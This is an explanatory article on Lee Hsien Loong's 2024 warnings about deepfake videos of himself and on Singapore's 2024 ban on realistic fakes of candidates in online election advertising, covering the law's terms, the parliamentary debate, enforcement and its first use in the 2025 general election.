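# Lee Hsien Loong's 2024 deepfake warnings and Singapore's ban on election deepfakes

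## What did Lee Hsien Loong warn about in 2024?

A deepfake is realistic audio, video or imagery of a person, made or altered with artificial intelligence. In June 2024 Lee Hsien Loong, who had just stepped down after almost twenty years as prime minister of Singapore, warned the public twice about deepfake videos of himself. One appeared to show him selling an investment, and others appeared to show him commenting on relations between the United States and China. That October Parliament passed a ban on realistic fakes of candidates in online election advertising while an election is under way. Singapore held its first general election under the ban in May 2025. At other times, fakes of political leaders fall under more general laws on online crime and falsehoods.

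Lee became prime minister in August 2004 and handed over to Lawrence Wong on 15 May 2024. He became Senior Minister the same day, a cabinet post that usually goes to former prime ministers or their deputies and generally carries no ministry. He also stayed on as chairman of the national research and innovation council, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2024)* (2024). He was sworn in as Senior Minister again after the 2025 election, as Abdul Aziz (2025) reported for the Malaysian news agency Bernama, and he still holds the post, alongside K. Shanmugam since July 2026. Lee was therefore a serving cabinet member when the fakes appeared in June 2024, and viewers abroad had some reason to take his words for the government's.

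### The investment video

The maker of such a video starts with real footage, usually a speech or an interview, so that the setting and lighting are genuine. Software then uses recordings of the target's voice to turn a script into speech that sounds like him. Another program redraws the area around his lips, frame by frame, to match the new speech. The rest of the picture can stay unchanged. A long-serving prime minister is a convenient target because the public has access to many hours of footage of him speaking clearly to a camera.

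Scammers had been using Lee's image since at least July 2023, when he warned of fake advertisements for cryptocurrency schemes. He said these tended to surface after a major speech or announcement, according to The Star's *Scammers misusing Singapore PM Lee Hsien Loong image in fake online ads* (2023). The first deepfake he publicised widely, that December, was an altered version of his March interview with the Chinese broadcaster CGTN. In it, Lee and the presenter discussed an investment platform supposedly designed by Elon Musk and approved by the Singapore government, and the presenter urged viewers to click a link and earn "passive income". Lee called such clips "very convincing but completely bogus", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Singapore PM Lee issues warning after deepfake video of him*, and said that scammers had faked Wong too.

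On 2 June 2024, less than three weeks into his new role, Lee wrote on Facebook that people might have seen a deepfake of him asking them to sign up for an investment product with guaranteed returns. "The video is not real!" he added. He attached a screenshot with the subtitle "I am glad to present you a new investment," according to The Star's *Ex-Singapore PM Lee warns that video of him promoting investment scam* (2024).

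This time the scammers altered footage of his 2023 National Day Message, the short address that the prime minister gives each August. In a post quoted at length in The Free Press Journal's *Singapore SM Lee Hsien Loong Again Targeted By Deepfakes* (2024), Lee said they had mimicked his voice, laid the fake audio over the real footage, and "even synced my mouth movements with the audio". He found this "extremely worrying" because viewers might be fooled into thinking he had really said the words. The word "even" suggests that the lip-syncing bothered him most, and he had good reason to be bothered. Five months earlier, *Public urged to be on guard* (Chia, 2023) had passed on experts' tips for spotting a deepfake, including looking for speech that does not match the speaker's lips. By Lee's account, the scammers had removed that sign, at least in this video.

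Lee repeated the old advice to proceed with caution if something sounds too good to be true. He also told people not to believe any advertisement in which he or another Singapore office holder promotes an investment, and to report it through the ScamShield Bot, a government reporting channel on WhatsApp. The rule about office holders is more useful because people can follow it without judging whether the picture is real, so it protects them even from a flawless fake.

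### The foreign-policy videos

Lee posted again on 27 June, this time about deepfakes that weren't selling anything. He shared screengrabs of two TikTok videos in which he seemed to talk about US-China relations amid the tensions in the South China Sea, and about both powers' dealings with the Philippines. One had more than 146,000 views and the other more than 190,000, according to TODAY's *SM Lee warns of 'malicious' deepfake videos of him* (2024). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the videos as emerging on 21 and 25 June in *Incident 988*. The newer video was the one with 146,000 views, which it gained in about two days, while the other had been out for about six.

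The clip with more views reused Lee's last interview as prime minister. The source of the other clip is less certain. TODAY reported that it looked like his 2022 National Day Rally speech, while Mothership (2024), a Singapore news site, traced it to the 2019 rally. In either case the footage was nearly two years old or older, which suggests that a fake like this needs little recent material.

Lee distinguished these videos from the scam. He wrote that their motive "may not be commercial", but that "their malicious intent is clear" because someone wanted to pass the views off as his own or the government's. He called this "dangerous and potentially harmful to our national interests". Neither Lee nor TikTok said who was responsible. Lee inferred the malice from the content, which is reasonable, though people also fake famous speakers simply to collect views, and his "may not" allows for that.

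TikTok told the broadcaster CNA on 28 June that it knew of the videos and had "taken action" to remove them. Its spokesperson cited a policy against AI-generated content that falsely shows public figures endorsing something or taking a position on a political issue. The policy covered both clips, but the older one had been online for six days when Lee posted his warning.

A month later, Benjamin Ang and Muhammad Faizal discussed the case in *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. They worried that foreigners who do not know Lee well could mistake the made-up opinion on the South China Sea for Singapore's foreign policy and trust the country less. They also cited a fake audio clip from a few weeks earlier, about the same dispute, in which President Marcos of the Philippines seemed to instruct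 his armed forces to respond to Chinese attacks. Ang and Faizal thought that clip could have raised tensions enough to cause unintended conflict. The Lee videos were much milder because they showed him commenting rather than giving orders, but they drew on the same dispute and reached a large audience.

In a commentary on malicious deepfakes, the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) wrote that a fabricated video of Lee making inflammatory remarks about China appeared on an encrypted messaging platform in June 2025. But the passage's footnote cites CNA's 2024 report on Lee's post of 27 June. The year is almost certainly wrong, and the platform probably is too.

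The investment scam video targeted the savings of people who trust Lee, most of them presumably Singaporeans, and anyone who paid would eventually notice that the money was gone. The foreign-policy videos could do harm just by being believed. Someone in Manila or Beijing could watch one, think a little worse of Singapore and never learn that it was fake. Nobody can total that effect on opinion abroad the way a bank can total its customers' losses to a scam.

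This difference also explains why Lee's advice changed between the two posts. A clip of him discussing US-China relations doesn't seem too good to be true, because he does talk about the subject, and he said himself that the fakes dealt with matters on which he had spoken. Viewers can't rule it out as they could an investment pitch, since ministers do discuss foreign policy. So in the second post he told people to check whether a video was real, and said that authentic ones appear on the Prime Minister's Office's YouTube channel and website and on official media sites. He also asked people who came across a fake to report it in the app.

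### Whether to share a fake as a warning

"Don't share them, not even to tell people that they are fake," Lee wrote. He explained that viewers might not read the comment and might take the video for real. In a video feed, the clip starts playing at once while the comment sits beside it in small type, and the next person to share the clip may leave the comment out. In March, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore had already asked the public not to share dubious content in its *Advisory on Detecting and Responding to Deepfake Scams* (2024), but it did not mention that sharing a fake to debunk it can also spread it.

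Both of Lee's June 2024 warnings included stills from the fakes. In December 2023 he had gone further and posted the CGTN deepfake itself, as Mothership (2023) and The Star's *S'pore PM warns against responding to deepfake videos of him* (2023) reported. Six months later, he told others not to do this. Perhaps he changed his mind in between, but he did not say so.

The stills are easier to defend because they have no audio, and Lee posted them from his own account with his denial attached. They also showed people which video he was warning about. But a still can lose its caption as easily as a video can. The one from 2 June had the sales pitch printed across it, so with Lee's text cropped out, it would have advertised the scam.

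The rule is best read, then, as applying to playable clips shared by ordinary users, whose followers have no particular reason to look for a correction. Officials have not held themselves to a stricter version. In May 2026 the police released footage of a faked video conference to teach the public, according to the Singapore University of Technology and Design's *Police release deepfake video footage and teach public the "3A Method"* (2026).

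### What a viewer can still check

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, which issued the March advisory, surveyed 1,050 people in Singapore and found that 78% were confident they could identify a deepfake, but only 25% could tell deepfake videos from legitimate ones when tested. Respondents often said they looked for lips out of sync with the sound, according to the agency's *CSA’s 2024 Cybersecurity Public Awareness Survey Shows an Improvement* (2025). Lee said the scammers had removed this flaw.

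Some deepfakes still have this flaw. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a faked conference that year with a false Prime Minister Wong, in which speech and lips did not match, all the sound came from a single account and the background was distorted. A businessman still lost S$4.9 million. Mismatched speech and lips are good evidence that a video is fake, but people under pressure miss them, and a perfect match is no evidence that a video is real.

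Victor Keong, a lecturer at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, made much the same point after that case. He said that lips, blinking and lighting are poor guides in a tense live call, and that it is safer to consider whether the caller wants money urgently, goes around official channels, or tries to stop the victim from checking with the institution. Official guidance on such requests has also become firmer. In March 2024 the cyber security agency wrote that public officials were "unlikely" to ask people to invest in third-party schemes. Two years later, the police wrote in their version of the guidance that officials "will not" do so or ask for transfers of money.

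None of this helps much with a political clip, which contains no suspicious request. Viewers can still follow Lee's advice to look for the original, but that is harder than it sounds. Someone who looked for the source of the rally clip would have found a real speech by the same man on the same stage. To expose the fake, they would have had to listen to the speech and notice that the clip's words were missing. A person who already doubts a video might do that, but few of the hundreds of thousands who scroll past it will.

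Lee warned about impersonation again on 30 July 2026, in a Facebook video that AsiaOne's *'A call from me?* (2026) describes. He acts out answering a call from someone who claims to be Lee Hsien Loong and tells him that his bank account "has been compromised" and he must move his money at once. After hanging up, he says that no government official will ever ask anyone over the phone to transfer money or handle valuables: "Not the police, and certainly not me!" In the caption, he cited the faked conference with Wong and wrote that "any of us can be taken in and scammed". He advised people who are unsure to hang up and call the ScamShield helpline on 1799, but gave no tips on recognising a fake voice.

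## What does the October 2024 law forbid, and how is it enforced?

On 9 July 2024, twelve days after Lee's post about the foreign-policy videos, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, discussed a temporary ban on election deepfakes at a Reuters conference. She mentioned South Korea's 90-day ban but doubted it would suit Singapore, where people don't know the polling date 90 days ahead (Chia, 2024, *Temporary deepfake ban discussed as way to tackle AI falsehoods*). Her ministry introduced a Bill on 9 September. Parliament passed it unanimously on 15 October, and it took effect on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The new law, the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, or ELIONA, added parallel bans to the laws on parliamentary and presidential elections.

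When they presented the Bill, neither the ministry nor Teo said that Lee's videos had prompted it. Chia mentioned the foreign-policy fakes in his article, but as background he supplied himself, not as a reason Teo gave. MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024) cited a "worrying trend of malicious deepfakes" in Singapore, including scams and extortion. The ministry argued that ministers could already act on individual falsehoods under POFMA, the 2019 law on online falsehoods, but that election law needed a specific power against fakes of candidates.

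Teo (2024), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, relied mostly on foreign cases. She cited robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to discourage voting in New Hampshire in January 2024, and a fake audio clip from Slovakia's 2023 election in which a leading candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. She also played MPs a deepfake of herself that one person had made in an hour. Lee's videos may have added to the urgency, but that is a guess.

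### The offence

The ban for parliamentary elections is section 61MA of the Parliamentary Elections Act. Under the text in the Law Revision Commission's *Parliamentary Elections Act 1954* (2025), a person commits an offence if all of the following are true:

- The person publishes the content in Singapore, or causes someone else to, during the election period. That period runs from the issue of the writ, the order that starts an election, to the close of polling.
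- The content is or includes online election advertising that relates to the election, and the person knows this or ought to.
- It contains audio, images or video of a candidate saying or doing something.
- The candidate did not in fact say or do that thing.
- It is realistic enough that some members of the public would be likely to believe it, and reasonably so.
- Someone made it wholly or partly with digitally generated or manipulated content.

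Publishing, under the law, includes forwarding and sharing. Older content counts as published again on any day someone takes a step to amplify it. Content also counts as published in Singapore if anyone in the country can open it, wherever it came from. It is less clear whether a person breaks the ban by uploading a fake the day before the writ and leaving it up.

"Online election advertising" is also a broad term. It covers online material, paid or unpaid, that can reasonably be regarded as intended to help or harm the electoral prospects of a party or candidate, even if it also has another purpose. The material relates to an election if it refers, openly or by implication, to the election itself, a candidate as a candidate, a competing party or an issue before the voters.

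Parliament put three illustrations into the section. In the first, a candidate who said "I do not support tax increases" seems to say "I support tax increases". In the second, the fake adds a long pause between two sentences the candidate did speak. In the third, a candidate promises public housing "on this land" at a vacant plot, and the fake changes the setting to a temple. A fake can therefore be banned even if the candidate spoke every word in it. The version for presidential elections, in the Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024), shows a candidate saying "I had a lot of fun today" outside a casino, when the real remark came from a kindergarten visit.

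A banned fake doesn't have to involve AI, because Photoshop, dubbing and splicing also count as digital manipulation. On the day the law took effect, Teo wrote of the danger from both "deepfakes and cheapfakes" (fakes made with simpler editing), according to The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025). She had told Parliament that cheapfakes can mislead just as well as deepfakes, and that the two are hard to distinguish now that ordinary editing software has AI built in.

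### Who has to believe the fake

Officials judge realism by how closely the content matches the candidate's features and mannerisms, and by flaws in the lighting, movement or sound. Teo added that including real people, events and places makes a fake more believable, and gave the example of a fake speech set at a familiar rally site. One of the TikTok fakes of Lee was similar, since it was built on footage of a National Day Rally.

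The ban can apply even if only "some members" of the public would reasonably believe the fake. Teo said that many MPs would find it hard to believe that the prime minister would give investment advice on social media, yet all of them had met residents who fell for such scams. At the end of the debate, she said that no segment of voters, "no matter how small", should vote on the basis of a false representation.

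The word "reasonably" narrows the ban. When MPs asked about memes and satire, Teo (2024), in *Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, replied that a reasonable person can tell a caricature from fact. Her two answers don't fit together perfectly, because a crude joke might fool a few people who rarely see memes, and a court would then have to decide whether their mistake was reasonable. A photorealistic meme gets no extra protection for being funny, but the safest reading is that cartoons, beauty filters and obviously composite posters are allowed because they don't mislead anyone about what a candidate said or did.

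Labels don't exempt a fake either, since viewers may miss a label and sharers can remove it. The ban covers fakes that help a candidate as well as those that hurt one. Teo said so when He Ting Ru, an MP from the opposition Workers' Party, asked about videos from India's election in which AI made candidates seem to speak languages they don't know. The section also has no exception for candidates who agree to the fake. Teo told another MP, Vikram Nair, that an AI-generated video of a candidate reading a speech breaks the ban even if a person wrote the speech by hand.

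The section exempts private or domestic communications, and news from authorised agencies (holders of newspaper permits or broadcasting licences). The minister can add other exemptions by regulation. Someone who forwards a clip, for example, also has a defence if they can prove, on the balance of probabilities, that they did not know the candidate's words or actions were false and had no reason to think so.

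The ban has no exception for someone who shares a fake in order to expose it, as Lee did in December 2023. A candidate who did the same with a political fake during an election would arguably commit the offence. Prosecution seems very unlikely, but the risk is one more reason to follow Lee's later advice against sharing fakes this way.

### From complaint to removal

Protection is automatic only once nominations close. Before that, people who plan to stand are protected only if they pay the election deposit and agree to let the Elections Department (ELD) publish their names. ELD updates the list daily, according to its *Modes of Campaigning*. The deposit in 2025 was S$13,500, about one month of an MP's allowance, as Mothership's *GE2025* (2025) reported. Serious candidates have to pay it anyway, so the main drawback of early protection is publicity. If a party keeps a new candidate secret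 until Nomination Day, that person is unprotected until nominations close, which in 2025 could have meant eight days without protection.

If a fake of a candidate appears, ELD advises the candidate to deny it publicly and send a request to the Returning Officer, the official in charge of the election. The candidate submits the request online, with a declaration that the content misrepresents them. One MP suggested requiring a formal statutory declaration, sworn before a commissioner for oaths, but Teo preferred the online form because it is quicker and a candidate who lies on it can lose their seat.

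The Returning Officer's team next tests whether the content is digitally generated or altered. Its tools include AlchemiX, a government program that compares the voice in a suspect video with recordings of the real speaker. The test can reveal editing, but it can't establish what a candidate said in private, so the Returning Officer relies heavily on the declaration for that. Teo admitted that the government is unlikely to have all the evidence itself.

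If the Returning Officer reasonably believes that someone has committed the offence, he can issue a corrective direction without waiting for a conviction. The direction can order the person who posted the fake, a party or candidate, a platform or an internet provider to take the content down, block access to it in Singapore or limit its spread. Teo expected recipients to comply within hours and promised that the public would be told about each direction. Members of the public can also report fakes. In exceptional cases, such as when the facts are widely known, the Returning Officer can act without a declaration.

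A recipient who disagrees can send evidence to the Returning Officer and, if that fails, ask the courts for judicial review. The 2025 campaign lasted only nine days, so a court could easily have ruled after the vote, too late to help anyone's campaign.

| Offence | Penalty on conviction |
|---|---|
| Publishing a banned fake | Fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both |
| Social media service fails to obey a corrective direction | Fine of up to S$1 million |
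| Anyone else fails to obey a corrective direction | Fine of up to S$1,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both |
| Candidate knowingly makes a false declaration | Fine of up to S$2,000, three years' exclusion from voting and standing, and loss of the seat if elected |

He Ting Ru asked whether a S$1 million fine was enough to deter companies like Meta and TikTok. Teo replied that the sum matched other Singapore laws on online content and that a conviction would also damage a platform's reputation. For companies of that size, the deterrent would have to come mainly from the reputational damage.

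The larger fine applies only to social media services, a gap the debate did not address. The Act puts instant messaging in a separate category, and a company in that category would face a maximum fine of S$1,000, even for ignoring an order about a fake in a huge public group.

### Lee's videos under the ban

Neither kind of video could have broken the ban in June 2024, because the ban did not yet exist. It would not have applied anyway, since no election was under way.

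If someone had posted the same videos during the 2025 general election, the ban's coverage would have depended on Lee's status as a candidate. The writ was issued on 15 April and polling day was 3 May, according to Chelvan and Chan (2025), in *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025*. Lee stood in Ang Mo Kio, according to ELD's *Alphabetical listing*. The ban therefore covered fakes of him from the close of nominations on 23 April, and would have covered them earlier if he had paid his deposit and agreed to be listed as a prospective candidate.

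The investment video would meet most of the law's conditions. It was digital and false, and it resembled Teo's example of a fake that some people would believe. But it would probably fail the advertising requirement, because the scammer wanted viewers' money. An additional electoral purpose would have been enough, but the sales pitch showed no sign of one. The ban would usually not cover a video like Teo's example, which is consistent with the department's advice that candidates report scam content to the police.

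The foreign-policy videos are harder to judge. If a senior figure in the governing party seems to take sides between the United States and China, some voters may change their minds about the party. The video need not mention the election if foreign relations are an issue before the voters. But the legal test is what the content can reasonably be regarded as intended to do, and the maker may only have wanted views or been aiming at an audience in Manila.

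Teo told Parliament that officials would make a "holistic assessment", including whether a fake could unduly influence voters. Under that approach, the Returning Officer would probably have ordered the videos taken down if Lee had complained. An added line about how to vote would have removed most of the doubt. But the ban would probably not have applied if someone had posted the same video on 14 April and nobody had shared it after the writ, or if someone had posted it on 4 May.

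### Objections in Parliament

The Workers' Party voted for the Bill, but He Ting Ru (2024), in *Elections Integrity of Online Advertising (Amendment) Bill*, had doubts about several parts of it. She thought news agencies could report on a fake without reproducing it, and worried that people who only skim headlines and images would think it was real. Teo said she was puzzled, because He Ting Ru also wanted short educational videos, which would have to show such content in some form. Teo also said that news outlets already reprint images of scams to warn readers. Her reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a teaching video can use an invented example and a newspaper can often use a still. He Ting Ru had also asked what would happen to an outlet that spread a fake carelessly, and Teo answered only that authorised agencies have a duty to report fairly and accurately.

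He Ting Ru pointed out that the Slovak clip had spread through Telegram, and asked how officials would decide what counts as private. Teo gave a clearer answer on this point, saying that they consider how many people in Singapore can see the content, whether the group is open or closed, and how the members know each other. Under the Act, a login or subscription doesn't make a group private. The law therefore covers a large group that strangers can freely join, but not a fake passed from one family chat to the next, however many people it reaches. That gap is probably worth accepting to keep officials out of family chats.

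He Ting Ru and Yip Hon Weng, another MP, also thought the ban too short, since a fake can change opinions long before the writ is issued. Teo answered that the government can't start a ban a set number of days before an election if the date hasn't been announced. That is an objection to copying South Korea's 90-day rule, but not to a year-round ban, which needs no polling date. For fakes published outside the ban period, Teo pointed to existing laws and to a code of practice for platforms that she planned for 2025.

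He Ting Ru doubted that the penalties would deter people outside Singapore's jurisdiction from making fakes. Teo replied that the ban applies whatever the maker's nationality, that foreigners may not publish election advertising, and that a separate law covers foreign interference. Those points are true, but someone abroad who never expects to visit Singapore has little to fear from a fine there. The corrective direction works better against these fakes, because a platform can block a video in Singapore even if nobody finds out who made it.

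Zhulkarnain Abdul Rahim and Nair asked why the ban covers only candidates, when a fake of a celebrity endorsing one could also sway voters. Teo asked in return how influential a person would have to be, and who would decide. She has a point that this line is hard to draw, but Parliament could have avoided drawing it by covering fakes of any real person. The Returning Officer would then have had many more complaints to check. The ban protected Lee in 2025 only because he was a candidate. It wouldn't protect a retired prime minister who wasn't running, even if a fake showed him endorsing a party the night before the vote.

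Several MPs wanted assurances of impartiality. Prime Minister Wong, whose party was contesting the 2025 election, appointed the Returning Officer for it. Teo replied to the MPs that the criteria are the same for every candidate and that officials don't consider whom a fake helps. She also cited the publication of directions and judicial review as safeguards. The rules are even-handed as written, but outsiders can check only the directions that the Returning Officer issues. Favouritism would be hardest to spot in the requests he refuses, which Teo did not promise to publish.

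Hany Soh raised the "liar's dividend", the advantage deepfakes give a dishonest politician, who can dismiss real footage as fake. Teo replied that officials run their own technical check and that a candidate who lies in a declaration can lose the seat. That should discourage anyone from using the takedown process to suppress a genuine recording. It does less about a candidate who tells reporters that a real clip is fake but never files a request, because the penalty applies only to false statements in the request.

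### South Korea, Brazil and California

Teo compared the Bill with three foreign laws as they stood in October 2024. South Korea banned campaign videos with AI-generated content for 90 days before an election, punishable by up to seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (almost S$50,000). Its election commission had removed 388 deepfakes. The Singapore government considered a similar ban on all political deepfakes during elections but decided against it because it saw nothing wrong with using AI to improve, say, the background of a campaign picture. Singapore's ban covers less, lasts for a much shorter time and carries a far lower maximum prison term.

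Brazil banned synthetic propaganda that helps or harms a candidate, and a candidate who broke the rule could lose their registration or seat. In Singapore, a false declaration leads to automatic loss of the seat, but section 61MA does not itself unseat a candidate who publishes a fake.

California had just passed an act requiring platforms to block deceptive deepfakes of candidates from 120 days before an election, whereas a platform in Singapore faces the S$1 million fine only if it disobeys a direction. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the act because it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

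## What happened when the ban met its first election?

President Tharman Shanmugaratnam dissolved Parliament on 15 April 2025, and the writ of election followed the same day. Nominations closed on 23 April, candidates campaigned until 1 May, and Singapore voted on 3 May after Cooling-off Day, a compulsory pause in campaigning. The ban applied throughout those 19 days, but until nominations closed, it protected only people on the Elections Department's list of prospective candidates.

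### What officials told candidates and voters

The Elections Department's *Campaigning Guidelines from Writ till Nomination Day* (2025) set out the ban and the complaint procedure for candidates and voters on the day of the writ. The next day, the police and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information warned in the *Joint Advisory on Online Conduct During General Election* (2025) that people no longer need sophisticated tools to deceive, and asked the public not to forward anything they were unsure of. The advisory also listed two other offences that can apply to a fake of anyone, candidate or not: communicating a false message, and knowingly spreading an online falsehood against the public interest. On 20 April the police warned about investment advertisements that misuse office holders, according to The Star's *Deepfakes target election* (2025).

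The Elections Department's *Campaigning Guidelines Applicable from Nomination Day till End of Polling* (2025) barred anyone from publishing or even resharing election material on the last two days of the election, Cooling-off Day (2 May) and Polling Day (3 May). A new deepfake posted on either day would have broken both this rule and the deepfake ban. Read literally, the rule also stopped candidates from posting a denial, which is the first thing the department advises them to do about a fake.

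### The AI videos on TikTok

AI clips of politicians were circulating before the writ of election was issued. *Will deepfakes impact Singapore's GE2025 election?* (Siew, 2025) describes two that CNA had reported. In one, Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister and Lee Hsien Loong's late father, climbs out of his grave. In the other, the opposition politician Chee Soon Juan squares up to Prime Minister Wong in public. The first clip could not mislead anyone, but the second shows two real politicians in a confrontation that never happened. Once the ban protected them, reposting it to make either man look bad could have been an offence if the clip looked real enough.

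CNA counted 73 AI-made videos about the election posted between 15 and 19 April, compared with 64 in the month up to 14 April, according to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). The rate rose from about two a day to nearly fifteen. Lee Hsien Loong appeared in some of the videos, along with several ministers and opposition politicians.

All 73 videos CNA counted were on TikTok. The Week and *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025* (Soon, Pang and Quek, 2026) both summarise the count, but neither explains how CNA searched, so it is unclear whether other platforms had fewer such videos or CNA did not look there. The count stops four days before nominations closed, so it does not cover the campaign itself.

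CNA thought 11 of the videos might break the law because they contained digitally made or altered visuals of prospective candidates. Wong appeared in seven of these. Adding videos that combined real footage of prospective candidates with AI elements, such as avatars or synthetic voice-overs, brought the total to 27.

Even the count of 11 is probably too high. The most widely circulated video, which had more than 70,000 plays, showed an AI portrait of Wong, with a synthetic voice speaking Thai and a caption announcing the dissolution of Parliament. The caption was true, few Singapore voters understand Thai, and it is hard to see which party the maker wanted to help. Other videos put politicians in football kit, imperial robes or a Wonder Woman costume, which no reasonable viewer would take for a real appearance. The 16 videos in the wider count are even weaker cases, because narration over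 genuine footage doesn't change what the candidate said unless the voice imitates the candidate. But a search like this can also miss the fakes that matter most, because convincing ones don't look AI-generated.

### Takedown orders

There appears to be no public record of a corrective direction against a deepfake of a candidate during GE2025. Officials probably issued none, since Teo had promised Parliament that the public would hear about each direction, and her ministry told CNA during the election that it would notify the public of any issues. The Returning Officer may still have turned down candidates' requests without announcing it, and TikTok may have removed videos under its own rules, as it did with the fakes of Lee in 2024.

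The corrective directions that the government announced on 25 April concerned foreign election advertising, not deepfakes. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the media regulator, ordered Meta to block several Facebook posts in Singapore because election law forbids foreigners from publishing election advertising. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Joint MHA-ELD Statement on Takedown of Foreign Online Election Advertising* (2025) names the people responsible. Iskandar Abdul Samad, treasurer of the Malaysian Islamist party PAS, had expressed support for a candidate. Zulfikar bin Mohamad Shariff, an Australian who had renounced his Singapore citizenship, had accused several Malay-Muslim MPs of failing their community, and a PAS youth leader had shared his post. According to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, Iskandar denied trying to influence the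 election.

These were real people giving their own opinions. The episode shows that officials were ready to use corrective directions during a campaign and to announce them. It didn't require them to establish what a candidate did or did not say, which is the hard part of a deepfake case.

### The fake of Halimah Yacob

On the day of the writ, Halimah Yacob, who was president from 2017 to 2023, wrote on Facebook about a deepfake video in which she seemed to criticise the government. She said she had never made such a video and it even had her voice. "This is scary how AI is being used to influence voters," she wrote, and said she would go to the police, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Halimah Yacob files police report over deepfake criticising government* (2025). She did not share the video because she didn't want to spread it further. Lee had also advised against sharing such videos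 ten months earlier.

Halimah was not a candidate, so the ban did not protect her. Otherwise her case seems close to what Parliament meant the ban to cover. By her account the video was digital and false, and voters could reasonably see an attack on the government at the start of an election as an attempt to take votes from the governing party. If a similar video had shown a protected candidate, the Returning Officer could have ordered platforms to block it, perhaps within hours, regardless of who made it. The offences in the police advisory might have applied to Halimah's case, but the police would have had to find an offender, who may be anonymous or abroad. The outcome of her report is unclear.

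Teo objected to protecting people who aren't candidates on the grounds that it would be hard to decide who was influential enough. That problem arises with actors, athletes and people with large online followings, but not with a former head of state. Parliament could have protected former presidents and prime ministers without deciding those harder cases.

A wider ban might still not have covered the video. If someone had posted it before the writ, the ban would clearly have covered only later sharing.

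### What voters said they saw

The researchers Soon, Pang and Quek surveyed 2,071 eligible voters for the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank, and the National University of Singapore. The survey ran from 5 May, two days after the vote, to 20 May. They set quotas for age, gender and race, weighted the answers to match the population, and excluded 1,142 other respondents who failed quality checks. Everyone answered online and had to be literate in English, Mandarin or Malay, so the results are weak evidence about voters who are rarely online.

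Of these voters, 64.3% said they had rarely or never come across AI-manipulated content during the election, and 35.8% said they had sometimes or more often. That 35.8% is higher than the TikTok count would suggest. It corresponds to about 850,000 of the 2.4 million people who cast valid votes, while the most widely circulated video CNA found had just over 70,000 plays when CNA reported on it. The question was about AI-manipulated content in general, so respondents may have been thinking of jokes, scam advertisements or videos from later in the campaign.

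Soon and colleagues also asked how far people agreed with eight statements about AI and elections, paraphrased here:

| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| I am concerned about large-scale disinformation campaigns | 65.4% |
| I am concerned about AI manipulating public opinion during elections | 63.4% |
| Deepfakes make it hard to trust what is true online | 64.3% |
| I am confident I can distinguish AI-manipulated content | 53.4% |
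| I am confident the government can protect elections from AI risks | 70.2% |
| I am confident state regulation can do so | 66.9% |
| I am confident website publishers will prevent misuse | 58.7% |
| I am confident technology companies will prevent misuse | 57.9% |

None of this shows how many deepfakes people saw. A voter fooled by a good fake would remember it as a real video and might well answer "never", while someone who wrongly suspected real footage would count it as a deepfake. Soon and colleagues warn that respondents may have overstated their skill, and cite a 2021 experiment in which people accurately judged their own detection ability for only about three of 16 videos. The cyber security agency's test, in which only a quarter of people could tell deepfakes from real videos, is another reason to distrust the 53.4%. The researchers asked about encounters and attitudes, but not about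 what people did when they suspected a fake, so the answers don't show whether voters checked such videos, reported them or passed them on.

The survey may overstate confidence in the government. Of the respondents, 66.9% said they had voted for the governing People's Action Party (PAP), close to its actual vote share of 65.6%. But only 15.8% said they had voted for the opposition, so PAP voters made up about 81% of those who named a side. Opposition supporters may have chosen not to say how they voted. But if the sample had too few of them, confidence among voters as a whole was probably lower.

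Respondents also said when they had decided how to vote, which bears on the complaint in Parliament that the ban was too short. Nearly a third (32.1%) had decided before the government called the election, when no ban was in force, though many of them were presumably loyal voters whom no video would have swayed. The 25.6% who decided on Cooling-off Day or Polling Day are a greater concern, because a fake released then would have been the hardest to correct in time.

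### Why were there so few?

Later in 2025, Teo said that Singapore had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes or large-scale coordinated misinformation, as paraphrased by Marketing-Interactive (2025). The evidence mostly supports her on deepfakes. AI videos did spike, but few of those CNA found were even arguably unlawful, and no fake of a candidate seems to have caused a public scandal. Her claim about coordinated misinformation is more doubtful. International IDEA reported over 5,000 coordinated Facebook comments by 29 April, all from a network of more than 900 fake accounts. The comments were clearly organised, but whether they amount to large-scale misinformation depends on their content.

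The small number of malicious deepfakes is harder to explain. The ban may have deterred some people, since Singaporeans posting under their own names risked prison. But AI videos multiplied in the week the ban began to apply, so it did not stop people making them altogether, though it may have steered them towards harmless ones. No earlier election offers a fair comparison, because convincing fakes were much harder to make in 2020.

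The nine-day campaign left little time for a deepfake to spread, but making one takes very little time, as Teo showed MPs with the deepfake of herself. She thought the short campaign amplified the risks, presumably because it also left little time for a correction.

Another possibility is that few people wanted to fake candidates. The PAP won 87 of the 97 seats, and a forger had little hope of changing that. Later videos suggest that there was still interest in Singapore politics. CNA found hundreds of Chinese-language AI videos on YouTube, seven in ten of which attacked Wong with invented stories about threats to his leadership, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos*. In July 2026, CNA found about 500 more on TikTok, with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia and over 3 million views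 in total, according to its *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026). People who want to spread a false story may not need to fake a candidate. They can have an invented presenter lie about Wong, and the ban would not cover that kind of video even during an election, because it does not fake Wong himself.

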